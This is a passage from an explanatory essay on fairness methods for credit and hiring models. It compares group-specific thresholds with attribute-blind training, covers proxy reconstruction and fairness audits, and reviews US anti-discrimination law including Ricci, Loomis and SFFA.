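The procedure also works on a purchased model that only answers yes or no. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) describe this version in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*. It needs only the number of people with each combination of group, outcome and model answer, which makes eight counts for two groups. The researchers warn that the result will not in general be as accurate as the best fair classifier, because a yes or no carries less information than a score.

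### How the methods perform

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, derived the best possible classifiers with and without the attribute. Both use thresholds that depend on group, but the classifier without the attribute has to estimate group from the other features, and it adjusts less when that estimate is uncertain. In simulated data, when the true positive rates could differ by up to 20 points, the lowest achievable error was 15.5% with the attribute and 21.7% without it. At 8 points, the errors were 16.1% and 26.3%, so excluding the attribute increased error more under the tighter limit. On US census records, with sex as the attribute, both versions of their method had almost the same error rate, about 15%, at every limit.

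Cruz and Hardt ran a much larger comparison, with 11,000 trained models on six datasets. They suspected that earlier studies had favoured new methods by comparing methods with different base models and different gaps in error rates between groups. Their remedy, unprocessing, takes any trained model, including one trained under a fairness constraint, and chooses the group-specific cut-offs that make it most accurate, however large the gap. They then took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted its cut-offs to meet a range of tolerated gaps. On all 11 tasks, it matched or beat every other model at every gap size.

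On three of the five main census tasks, the best base model had originally been trained with a fairness method. The post-processing also took little compute, while some of the constrained training methods took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary training.

However, none of the 11,000 runs withheld the attribute. The comparison is good evidence that a developer who is allowed to use race at prediction time has little reason to do anything more complicated than adjust cut-offs. It doesn't measure how much accuracy a developer loses when they are not allowed to use race. Some of the tasks were also easy. When Cruz and Hardt kept only the two largest racial groups, the unadjusted models already had gaps below ten points on four of the five census tasks, and below one point on two.

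Later results are mixed. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on census records. At nearly the same gap in equalized odds, post-processing reached 80.3% accuracy and the paper's own training method reached 83.3%. The post-processed model also ranked people less accurately. This may be because it started from a weaker base model, the problem Cruz and Hardt describe, or because post-processing itself made the ranking worse. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports that equalized odds post-processing was among the most reliable methods tested for models trained on artificial data built to protect privacy.

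*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tested Cruz and Hardt's own software and found that it did very well when the output was a yes or no. When the output was a score, as it would be if a loan officer saw the score and made the final decision, its ranking quality fell from 81 to below 70, on a scale where random guessing gets 50. The paper also trained ten methods on people's guesses about how pupils would do at school, then checked the predictions against the pupils' actual results. The methods that had looked best against the guesses did worse against the results. The method that seems to lose the least accuracy therefore does so only as measured against the records, and a lender with biased records could gain nothing by using it.

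In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied one widely used threshold tool to eight tasks, from lending to bar exams. The tool narrowed the gap in favourable or unfavourable predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where it originally exceeded 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was under 5 points.

Most of the tool's failures on large gaps came from how the gaps were measured. One test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and groups that small determined the reported gap. When only groups of at least 30 people were counted, the tool worked in 13 of the 14 cases. The last failure disappeared once Narla chose the cut-offs on records that the model had not been trained on. Two of the eight tasks used the same law school data, so the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest.

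A model of loan defaults flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. The adjustment reduced that ratio to 0.97, but it did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, when only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from Narla setting the tool to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters as much total weight as the more numerous repayers, while the original model used a standard cut-off. A lender that checked only the ratio would have seen an improvement while refusing ten times as many people.

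### Asking everybody, and believing the answers

A training-only method needs group membership only for past customers, or a sample of them, while group-specific cut-offs need it for every applicant for as long as the lender uses them. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) cites this need as a serious obstacle to using post-processing in practice. American car lenders are not allowed to ask applicants for it. Jagielski and colleagues think encryption doesn't solve the problem, because a company and a regulator might manage an encrypted calculation once, to train a model, but probably not for each decision.

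The lender also has to decide what to do with applicants who won't state their group. If it gives them A's cut-off, members of B lose out by keeping their group private. If it gives them B's, everyone in A's middle band has an incentive to leave the question blank.

Applicants could also lie about their group. Under the policy that approves 140 of B's 200 middle-band applicants, a middle-band applicant from A has no chance of a loan, but would have a 70% chance by claiming to be from B. If half of A's 100 middle-band applicants do this and the lender keeps approving 70% of everyone who claims to be in B's middle band, it makes 35 more loss-making loans and the true gap grows from 2 points to 9.

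Age is easy to verify, but race usually isn't. Brazil has faced this problem nationally since a 2012 law reserved some federal university places by race, based on what candidates declared. After cases of fraud, many universities set up panels to judge whether candidates looked Black or mixed-race, and few people would want a bank to judge its applicants that way.

### Where the law already allows it

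US law lets credit scores use age within limits, but protected attributes are used most freely in medicine, where clinical formulas routinely include sex and age. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals to look for decision tools that use race, sex and similar characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it did not ban such tools.

Race has worked less well than sex as an input. The 2009 version of the kidney equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function on average at the same creatinine level. In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got an estimate of 21 and could not yet start. Lesley Inker and colleagues found in 2021 that the adjusted equation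 put Black patients' kidney function about 4 units too high, and specialists then adopted a version without race. The national transplant network later credited more than 14,000 Black patients with the waiting time they had missed.

So including the attribute did not guarantee an accurate estimate for the group. Sex stayed in the equation because it tracks a difference in muscle that doctors can explain, but nobody had a good explanation for the race multiplier. Doctors can now check a doubtful estimate with a second blood marker, cystatin C.

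The best-known court case on the question is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from Wisconsin. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the sentencing judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS uses sex but not race. Loomis argued that considering his sex violated his right to due process. The state replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would overstate women's risk.

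The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled for the state, holding that using sex served accuracy and had no discriminatory purpose, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in choosing the sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports that include a score to carry warnings, including one that some studies had found such tools more likely to label minority offenders high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court did not decide whether scores that use sex would survive the stricter test that courts apply when a government treats men and women differently.

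## Does a model denied the attribute reconstruct it?

A model that isn't given people's group membership can still treat groups differently if its other inputs reveal enough about it. In their 2018 NeurIPS paper, Lipton and colleagues made this their main objection to methods that use the protected attribute only in training. They argue that such methods bring the attribute back through other features, sort people within a group by irrelevant characteristics, and lose more accuracy than group-specific thresholds would. Mathematicians have since derived the best possible attribute-blind rule, and it relies on an estimate of each person's group.

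### Why a blind rule can at best tie

The theorem assumes that the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and wants the best rule that keeps the gap or ratio between groups' approval rates within some limit. A lender that may use the attribute does best with a separate cut-off for each group. That lender could also choose any rule that ignores the attribute, so no method that uses the attribute only in training can do better than group-specific cut-offs.

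In the lending example, the blind policy that adds all 180 middle-band easterners has approval rates of 64% and 62% and costs 18. The aware policy with the same two-point gap costs 14, because it makes 40 fewer losing loans. A lender that knew everyone's group could refuse the 20 of those easterners who belong to A, then 20 from B, without changing the gap.

The two approaches perform equally well when the other features fully determine a person's group. Suppose everyone in the east belonged to B and everyone in the west to A. The lender could rewrite any rule about group as a rule about district and make identical decisions about all 1,000 people. An auditor who read the list of inputs would find no protected attribute, even though the lender was in effect applying a separate cut-off to each group.

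The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss when the features only partly reveal group membership. In Hou and Zhang's simulations, the loss was several percentage points of error, but on census records it was close to zero.

### Short hair and machine learning

Partial information causes a different problem, which Lipton and colleagues illustrate with invented hiring data. In the data, employers hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so men got most of the jobs. The data also include hair length, which did not affect hiring but was greater on average among women. Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier on these data with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, which made the hiring rates of men and women almost equal.

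In a hiring example, a model without access to sex met its fairness constraint partly by rewarding long hair. Some short-haired women were rejected even though they had enough experience to be hired under the old practice, and some long-haired men were hired despite having too little experience. A real hiring model is unlikely to include hair length, but a model trained under such a constraint can use any feature that correlates with sex.

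Lipton and colleagues then used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so they simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They trained one ordinary model on the altered data and one with the constraint. The remaining features, such as country and field of interest, predicted sex only a little better than chance.

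The constraint changed 43 people from acceptance to rejection, 38 men and 5 women, so the method mostly did what its designers intended. But it rejected the 5 women because their data resembled the men's, even though it was meant to help women.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), a critique of fairness metrics, points out that the constrained model in the admissions case favours applicants in specialisms that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This gives a woman who wants to work in machine learning a reason to apply for something else. Over time, the correction could reinforce the separation of men and women into different fields, which it should help undo.

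Lipton and colleagues also compared the two approaches on five public datasets, covering income, bank marketing, credit card default, and employee and customer turnover. The protected attribute was sex or marital status. Group-specific thresholds gave the better trade-off between accuracy and parity, as the theorem predicts. These results measure only averages, so they are weaker evidence of harm to particular people than the admissions case.

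### The best rule without the attribute

*Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* (Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, 2023) derives the most accurate classifier that satisfies demographic parity without receiving the attribute. The classifier's cut-off depends on the probability that a person belongs to each group, so a blind method that satisfies demographic parity cannot be more accurate by avoiding guesses about group.

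Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, extended the result to any permitted gap, and Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, to any break-even point. For the lender, the rule is to approve an applicant with features x if

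P(repay | x) ≥ c + t × [P(A | x) ÷ P(A) − P(B | x) ÷ P(B)]

Here c is the break-even point of 0.7. The bracket compares how common group A is among people with these features with how common it is overall, and subtracts the same comparison for B. It is positive for someone whose features are typical of A, negative for someone whose features are typical of B, and zero when the features reveal nothing about group. The size of the adjustment depends on t, and t = 0 gives the lender's ordinary profit-maximising rule.

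In the eastern middle band, 20 of the 180 applicants belong to A and 160 to B. A and B each make up half of all applicants overall, so the bracket is 0.11 ÷ 0.5 − 0.89 ÷ 0.5, or −1.56. With t at 0.08, the cut-off falls from 0.7 to 0.58, just below these applicants' 0.6 chance of repaying.

| Applicants | Share in B | Bracket | Cut-off | Chance of repaying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band, east | 67% | −0.67 | 0.65 | 0.9 | Approve |
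| High band, west | 11% | 1.56 | 0.82 | 0.9 | Approve |
| Middle band, east | 89% | −1.56 | 0.58 | 0.6 | Approve |
| Middle band, west | 33% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.6 | Refuse |
| Low band, east | 86% | −1.43 | 0.59 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Low band, west | 27% | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.3 | Refuse |

The lender uses the credit band both to predict repayment and to estimate the applicant's group, which is why the cut-off in the east is lower for the middle band than for the high band. So the group estimate also draws on features that do not look like proxies.

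Gaucher and colleagues note that guessing each applicant's group and then applying the aware policy's cut-offs doesn't in general produce parity. The aware policy approves the high band and 70% of B's middle band, so its approval rates are 60% for A and 58% for B. If the lender guessed group from district, it would approve the high band and 70% of middle-band applicants in the east, including some from A, but reject B's middle-band applicants in the west. The rates would then be about 63% for A and 52% for B. The optimal rule accounts for how uncertain each guess is.

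#### Post-processing without the attribute

The formula also gives a recipe for adjusting an ordinary model after training:

1. Fit a model of repayment on past applicants' features.
2. Fit a second model, on the same features, of the chance of belonging to each group.
3. Pick a value of t, apply the rule to past applicants and measure the gap. Raise t if the gap is too wide and lower it if there is room to spare.
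4. For each new applicant, calculate the two probabilities and compare the chance of repaying with the cut-off.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the gap in A's favour never widens as t rises, so the search in step 3 is quick. The lender needs group labels only for past applicants, in steps 2 and 3. If the lender later wants a different gap, it changes one number and keeps both models unchanged.

With only three bands, the gap drops straight from 30 points to 2 when t reaches about 0.064. To get a gap between those values, the lender would have to choose among the middle-band easterners at random, as it did under the reductions method.

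Zeng and colleagues give corresponding formulas for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which also need separate estimates of repayment for each group. In the lending example, the policy in the table comes close to equal true positive rates anyway. It approves 78% of A's expected repayers and 77% of B's, compared with 75% and 45% under the high-band rule.

They also show that each further reduction in the gap costs at least as much as the one before. Each of the first 28 points costs the blind lender about 0.64. To remove the last two, it has to refuse about 13 high-band westerners, most of whom belong to A, at a cost of about 1.29 a point. Full parity therefore costs the blind lender 20.6, compared with 15 for the aware lender.

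Yang and colleagues extend the approach to several protected attributes at once by replacing the bracket with a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends it to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as approve, refer to a loan officer, or refuse. Its blind method can act during or after training. The paper's comparison includes FRAPPÉ, which turns a training penalty into a separate correction module that a developer can add to a finished model without retraining.

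### Losing the order within a group

Group-specific thresholds approve applicants within each group in order of their chance of repaying. If the lender approves someone from B with a 60% chance, it also approves everyone from B with a 90% chance. Rules that ignore group membership generally can't guarantee this.

Divol and Gaucher studied numerical predictions, such as salaries, where demographic parity means that the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. They proved that the best blind prediction under this constraint depends only on a person's expected outcome and how strongly the person's features point to one group or the other. Two candidates with the same expected salary can therefore get different predictions because one has a hobby or an address that is more common among women.

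They also proved a more general result. If the unadjusted predictions differ between groups, and no combination of features reveals anyone's group with certainty, then every blind prediction that satisfies demographic parity, including the best one, ranks some people in the wrong order within their own group.

The proof is by contradiction. If an adjusted prediction preserved the ranking within each group, an analyst could convert it back into the unadjusted prediction with a fixed table for each group. But a blind model gives people with the same features the same prediction whatever their group, and every combination of features occurs in both groups, so the two tables would have to agree. Since the adjusted predictions have the same distribution in both groups, the unadjusted predictions would too, and there would have been no gap to remove.

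For yes-or-no decisions, Divol and Gaucher use a weaker condition they call envy-free within a group. A decision rule violates it by refusing someone the unadjusted rule would have approved while approving someone from the same group the unadjusted rule would have refused. The best blind rule generally violates this condition unless the adjustment only adds approvals or only removes them.

The lender's 64% and 62% policy only adds approvals, so nobody in the high band loses a loan. Under the cap of 450 loans, the blind policy also removes some approvals. It refuses about ten high-band members of B, who have a 90% chance of repaying, while lending to 80 members of B with a 60% chance. The aware lender refuses nobody in B's high band.

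A blind lender may also be unable to rely on a single adjusted score. Normally, when the break-even point rises, a lender can keep the score and raise the cut-off, so that it approves only people it would have approved before. Divol and Gaucher show that this always works when the rule uses the attribute but can fail when it doesn't. In some populations, the best blind rule refuses a person at a low break-even point but approves the same person at a higher one, even though fewer people get loans overall. The lender would then need a new calculation for each break-even point.

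### Testing for reconstruction

An auditor who knows people's repayment records and groups can look for reconstruction directly by comparing the scores of people who are equally likely to repay. The reweighed model would fail this check, because it scored middle-band applicants higher in the east than in the west even though repayment rates were the same in both.

Ferrara's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test that needs no repayment records. It uses Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a model's output among its inputs, to give each feature a positive or negative contribution for each person. The auditor then trains a second classifier, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict the protected attribute from those contributions. If it does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently,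 even if their approval rates are equal. For example, a model might favour women through one feature and penalise them equally through another, which a comparison of approval rates would miss.

The test can catch group information that a lender's decisions barely reveal. Under the 64% and 62% policy, someone who sees only the decisions can guess an applicant's group correctly 51% of the time. In the Shapley values, however, the district contributes positively for every easterner and negatively for every westerner. An inspector could use these values to tell where each person lives, and from that guess the group correctly for 80% of applicants.

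But the inspector would also flag the ordinary high-band rule, because the contributions of the credit band alone are enough to guess group correctly 65% of the time. Any model that uses a feature whose distribution differs between groups fails this standard, and that includes almost every useful model. The rise from 65% to 80% is more informative than either figure because it comes from adding the district.

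Ferrara's other test, CONDOR, is for rankings whose scoring formula is secret. It removes whatever the task-relevant features can explain from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures whether what is left of each is still associated. The result depends on what the auditor counts as task-relevant. If only the credit band counts, the high-band rule passes. The 64% and 62% policy fails, because it approves 80% of B's middle band and 20% of A's. If the auditor accepts the district as relevant too, the same policy passes, since people with the same band and district always get the same decision. No statistical test can establish whether a lender had a good reason to use the district.

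Small numbers are another difficulty. Ferrara points out that as auditors divide people into finer groups, chance alone produces apparent violations. He proposes calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect in a group of a given size. The ten high-band members of B whom the capped lender refused are 1% of its applicants, so an auditor with a sample of the decisions might see only one or two of them.

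### Models that read free text

The discussion so far assumes a short list of features that a developer can inspect one at a time. A language model reading a cover letter or a loan officer's notes has no such list, and the text may reveal the applicant's sex or race through a pronoun, a college's name or a turn of phrase.

Language models are good at inferring personal attributes from text. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave models real Reddit users' comments and asked for details such as location, income and sex. The models' first guesses were right up to 85% of the time. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed that models can also act on such clues without being asked to identify a group. They gave models the same statements in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what jobs the speakers might have. The models matched the African American English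 speakers with less prestigious jobs, although the prompts never mentioned race.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested several leading models on hiring decisions in 2025. Telling a model not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests, but it failed when the tests included realistic details such as a company description or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. A college affiliation was enough to produce the bias, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of it.

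The researchers reduced the difference by editing the models' internal representations. They ran each model on simple invented examples with known race and sex, and found the directions in its internal activity that separate the groups. When the model then assessed a new candidate, their software set its activity along those directions to a neutral value. The method is training-only because it uses race and sex labels only to find the directions. It reduced the difference to below 2.5% in every test, and usually to under 1%, with little loss of general ability. It requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an online service normally can't use it.

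Nora Belrose and colleagues devised an editing method in 2023 that provably stops any linear classifier from recovering an attribute from a representation, but a nonlinear classifier may still succeed. With the image models discussed earlier, attackers who had access to the internal representations could infer the protected attribute almost as well after a fairness intervention as before it.

Editing out the attribute also works against the other methods in this section. It is meant to give two candidates with equivalent CVs the same result, so it won't close a gap that comes from differences between the groups' CVs. A lender that removed every trace of group from its use of the district would be back at 60% and 30%. The optimal blind rule narrows the gap only because the features still carry information about group, so a developer who removes that information can no longer reach parity with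 only a modest loss.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of training-only methods can accept the mathematics and still argue that a blind rule gives people with the same features the same answer. Under the aware policy, a middle-band applicant from A is refused a loan that a neighbour from B with an identical record receives. Under the blind policy, the 20 middle-band members of A who live in the east get loans along with their neighbours. Lipton and colleagues count those 20 loans as waste, but someone who objects to decisions based on race would see them as the reason to prefer the blind policy.

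Another reply is that group-specific thresholds are the wrong comparison for a lender that may not use them. Its realistic alternatives are to leave the gap at 30 points or to approve the middle band for everyone, which costs 30 and leaves a gap of 10 points. Reducing the gap to two points at a cost of 18 looks good next to those, and the theorem is no reason for the lender to do nothing.

Some defenders would use proxies deliberately. A 1997 Texas law guaranteed students in the top tenth of their high school class a place at the state's public universities. It brings in Black and Hispanic students partly because many high schools have few students of any other background, but it also helps white students at poor rural schools. This defence works only if the proxy marks a real disadvantage. Attending a weak school plausibly does, but hair length does not, and neither does the lender's district,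 since it has no effect on repayment.

Developers can also remove features that have no bearing on the outcome before they train. That would have prevented the hair-length result, and it is good practice, but it makes parity harder to reach. Suppose the lender drops the district and still wants approval rates of 64% and 62%. With only the credit band, the most profitable way to reach those rates is to approve the entire middle band and refuse 120 of the 450 high-band applicants at random, 40 of them from B. Profit falls to 36, half of what the lender would earn using the district, and the lender refuses stronger applicants while approving weaker ones. The credit band is now the proxy, and removing it would leave the model with no features.

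Lipton and colleagues prefer open use of the attribute to methods that conceal the same adjustment. The post-processing recipe partly addresses their concern, because an auditor can examine both the value of t and the model that estimates group. A lender could publish both, but that would give any rejected applicant written proof that the lender estimated everyone's race and changed the cut-off based on those estimates.

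## Is using the attribute in training unequal treatment in law?

To win a lawsuit against a lender that trained its model to approve more people from group B, an applicant from group A would have to show that the training was disparate treatment. The main US statutes don't mention training. Lawyers have argued the question mostly under Title VII, which covers employment, and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Much of the argument is about Ricci v. DeStefano, a case involving firefighters.

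### The exam New Haven threw out

New Haven, Connecticut, used written and oral exams to choose which firefighters to promote. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) describes how carefully the city's contractor designed them. The contractor interviewed a disproportionate number of minority firefighters about the job and put two minority assessors on every three-person oral exam panel. Many candidates studied for months at their own expense. All ten people eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white, and of the nine eligible for captain, seven were white and two were Hispanic. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and refused to certify the results. Some of the firefighters who had passed then sued for disparate treatment.

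The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It held that New Haven had rejected the promotion exam results because the top scorers were white, and that a good motive did not change this. An employer may make such a race-based decision to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A gap in results between groups is not enough. New Haven also needed strong evidence either that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative, and it had neither.

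But the Court did not object to the oversampling or the mixed panels. It said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A lender that redesigns its scorecard before anyone applies therefore resembles New Haven's contractor, while one that scores 1,000 applicants, sees approval rates of 60% and 30% for two groups, and switches models before sending out decisions looks more like the city.

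### One rule for everybody

Harned and Wallach (2020), in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines*, argue that training-only methods comply with Title VII. Their main reason is that the employer applies one system to every applicant and never classifies anyone by race when deciding. They compare using race in training to an audit. Employers with 100 or more workers must report their workforce by race and sex, and universities record applicants' race partly to check their admissions for bias. On this view, a developer who uses race in training does the same check before decisions are made instead of afterward. Ignacio Cofone reached a similar conclusion about pre-processing in 2019.

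Harned and Wallach also consider how a plaintiff would try to prove discrimination if the employer did not admit to it. She would point to a similar applicant of another race who got the job, the employer would give a legitimate reason, and she would have to show that the reason was a pretext. They expect her to fail to show pretext, as long as the employer used a reasonable definition of fairness, because the employer finalized the system before she applied, used it for everyone, and can name the features that explain why the other applicant was hired.

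The comparison with auditing is the weak part of the argument. Counting approvals by group changes none of a lender's decisions, but training under a fairness constraint changes some of them. Harned and Wallach also concede in a footnote that a training-only method has no legal advantage over using race directly if the feature that separates two applicants is irrelevant to the job and is a proxy for race. They warn developers not to include every available feature. The lender's district fits this exception, since it has no effect on repayment and 80% of easterners belong to B.

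### Affirmative action that needs a defence

Bent takes the opposite view. He argues that the person who tells a computer to meet a racial constraint has motives, even though the computer has none, and that *Ricci* rules out benevolence as an excuse. He also thinks a plaintiff could prove causation more easily than in most discrimination cases, because an expert could remove the constraint, retrain the model, and see whether the plaintiff would have been hired.

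The employer would then need a defence, and Bent doubts it could meet the *Ricci* standard. If the unconstrained model predicts who will do the job well, the employer would probably have won the disparate impact case, so it can't claim it had to act. He prefers an older defence, the voluntary affirmative action plan, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987). Such a plan must respond to a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job and not unnecessarily harm other workers' interests. If it reserves a number of places, it must also be temporary. In *Weber*, a company reserved at least half the places on a training scheme for Black workers until their share of its skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce.

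Bent would extend the defence to an employer that tests a model before using it and finds that it would produce a legally significant gap. He draws on a federal appeals court in New York that distinguished forward-looking procedures that benefit a whole class from changes to existing results, which *Ricci* governs. He also argues that the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race doesn't cover these models, because Congress applied it to "employment related tests", a narrower term than the "employment practice" used elsewhere in the statute, and the debates were about aptitude tests.

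None of this helps a lender much, because *Weber* and *Johnson* are employment cases. The nearest equivalent in credit was the special purpose programme, but for-profit lenders are no longer allowed to use race to define who qualifies for one.

*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) looks at government bodies, which the Constitution binds directly. The University of Michigan used to give minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point admissions scale, and the Supreme Court struck this down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). Ho and Xiang see a group-specific threshold as another form of the same policy. They think training-only methods look more neutral but still carry a serious risk of strict scrutiny. A method that gives up more accuracy than it needs to for a given gain in fairness may not be narrowly tailored enough to pass. In the lending example, the blind policy costs 18 to reach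 a two-point gap that a group-specific policy reaches for 14. On this argument, blindness at prediction time could count against a method in court, even though it is meant to make the method lawful.

Ho and Xiang look to the cases on government contracts for a legal basis for using the attribute. Courts have let public bodies favour minority-owned firms by a fixed amount, for instance by adjusting their bid prices, if the body has strong evidence of discrimination in which it played a part. The usual evidence is a study comparing minority-owned firms' share of qualified bidders with their share of contracts. A public agency using a model could likewise estimate how much of the gap between groups its own past conduct caused, and correct that much. If a public lender could trace 10 of the 30 points between A and B to its own earlier discrimination, it would have grounds to close those 10.

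They acknowledge that this leaves much untouched, such as a gap that comes from schools, housing or another organisation's data. An agency with no record of discrimination might be unable to correct a bias it foresees. The contracting programmes have also become more limited since they wrote. In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged, and in 2025 the Department of Transportation dropped similar presumptions from its own programme.

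### A closer look at how race enters

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, disagrees with Bent, Ho and Xiang, arguing that a court should ask whether a method discriminates against anyone before asking whether it can be justified. She argues that employers often take race into account without discriminating. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), an employer advertised a post nationally to attract a diverse pool and hired a woman over a male internal candidate. The court held that having to compete against a larger number of qualified people was not a legal injury. In *Maraschiello v. Buffalo* (2013), a city replaced its police promotion exam partly to get more racially balanced results. A white police captain who lost out could not rely on *Ricci*, because the city had changed its method for the future.

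Kim therefore sorts the techniques by what the developer does with race.

| What the developer does | Kim's assessment |
|---|---|
| Repairs faulty data, for example by dropping supervisors' ratings that mark down equally productive Black workers | Lawful |
| Predicts a better target, such as illness instead of the cost of care | Lawful |
| Removes a feature after judging it unjustified, such as a defendant's relatives' criminal records | Probably lawful |
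| Lets software remove features or adjust the model until the gap is acceptable | Uncertain |
| Ranks each group separately so that the same share of each succeeds | Probably unlawful |
| Gives the model race at prediction time, so that other features can count differently by group | Sometimes lawful |

Kim's rule of thumb for uncertain cases is that a model is more vulnerable to legal challenge the more it seems designed to produce proportional results for their own sake, and safer the more its designers can give substantive reasons for each choice.

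Bent and Kim disagree most sharply about causation. Bent's experiment of switching off the constraint assumes that the employer would otherwise have used one particular model. Kim replies that there are many possible models, and that which one a developer ends up with depends partly on chance. Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson found that removing one person from the training data can change the result for somebody else. On this view, considering race changes a rejected applicant's odds and may even improve them. Kim's reply is convincing when a developer chooses among models that nobody has used. It is much weaker when the developer had a finished model, measured the gap and then added the constraint, because the alternative model already exists.

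Deborah Hellman, another legal scholar, takes a position close to Kim's. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that using a racial classification only sometimes amounts to disparate treatment. Collecting racial data does not, and neither does including race in a police description of a suspect, because the description makes no generalisation about a racial group. She would let an algorithm use race to decide which other traits to rely on, such as whether to count unstable housing against a defendant. Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, report that she defends separate racial "tracks" of this kind but not separate risk thresholds. Kim and Hellman would therefore each permit some uses of race that Harned and Wallach regard as plainly unlawful. However, Regulation B forbids lenders to use race in credit scores at all.

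### After the Harvard decision

All of these articles except Purves and Davis's predate *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious university admissions as practised until then. The ruling made any method subject to strict scrutiny harder to defend, so it now matters more whether strict scrutiny applies to training-only methods. The Court did not directly decide whether a university may choose race-neutral criteria because they will increase diversity.

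*Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (Hellman, 2024) examines whether a university may use race-neutral methods to increase racial diversity. Earlier Supreme Court rulings point both ways. The Court used to tell universities to try race-neutral methods before using race, which implies that such methods are lawful. But it also treats a neutral rule as racial if an official adopted it to exclude a group. It is therefore not obvious why a university may use class rank to admit more Black students when it may not use postcodes to exclude them.

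She answers that equal protection contains two separate bans, one on treating people differently by race and one on intending to harm them. In her view, a class-rank rule adopted for diversity breaks neither, and it is a mistake to combine the two into a third ban on intending a racial result. Her reading would protect most methods that use the attribute only in training. It is harder to apply to decisions with a fixed number of places, where the *SFFA* majority saw every advantage to one applicant as a disadvantage to another. Under the cap of 450 loans, the blind lender refuses 80 high-band applicants from A whom it would otherwise have approved. It doesn't intend to harm them, but it knows that some applicants like them will be refused.

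Appeals courts have so far upheld neutral rules of this kind. A selective public school in Virginia changed its admissions criteria, and Boston distributed most places at its own selective schools by postcode. The challengers lost both cases, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeals in 2024. The judges gave weight to the fact that the groups said to have been harmed were still doing well compared with their share of applicants or of the city's children. A lender with approval rates of 64% for A and 62% for B could make the same argument. Justice Alito, who wanted to hear both cases, objected that this reasoning tolerates moderate discrimination against any successful group.

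The Justice Department has taken the other side. In a July 2025 memo, Attorney General Pam Bondi told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria can be "unlawful proxies" if an organisation selects them because they correlate with a protected characteristic, or applies them in order to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. One of the memo's examples is recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial make-up. The memo is guidance and does not bind courts, but raising the weight on a district because most of its residents belong to B comes close to that example.

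Two Supreme Court decisions also matter, although neither concerns a model. *Muldrow v. St. Louis* (2024) held that a worker challenging a job transfer must show some harm, but not significant harm. This may weaken older rulings that dismissed small disadvantages. *Ames v. Ohio* (2025) held that members of majority groups face no higher burden of proof than anyone else.

*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) bears on the defence that the law required the use of race. After a federal judge found that Louisiana's congressional map probably violated the Voting Rights Act, the state drew a new one with a second majority-Black district. The Supreme Court struck down the new map, holding that the act, properly read, had not required the second district, so the state had no compelling reason to use race. The ruling makes the defence harder to rely on for anyone who debiases a model to comply with disparate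 impact law, because they would need to show that the law actually required it. In ordinary consumer credit, the CFPB has now withdrawn its disparate impact requirement.

### Reweighing, searching and estimating

Kim noted in 2022 that no court had ruled on a debiased model, so the positions can only be tried out on examples.

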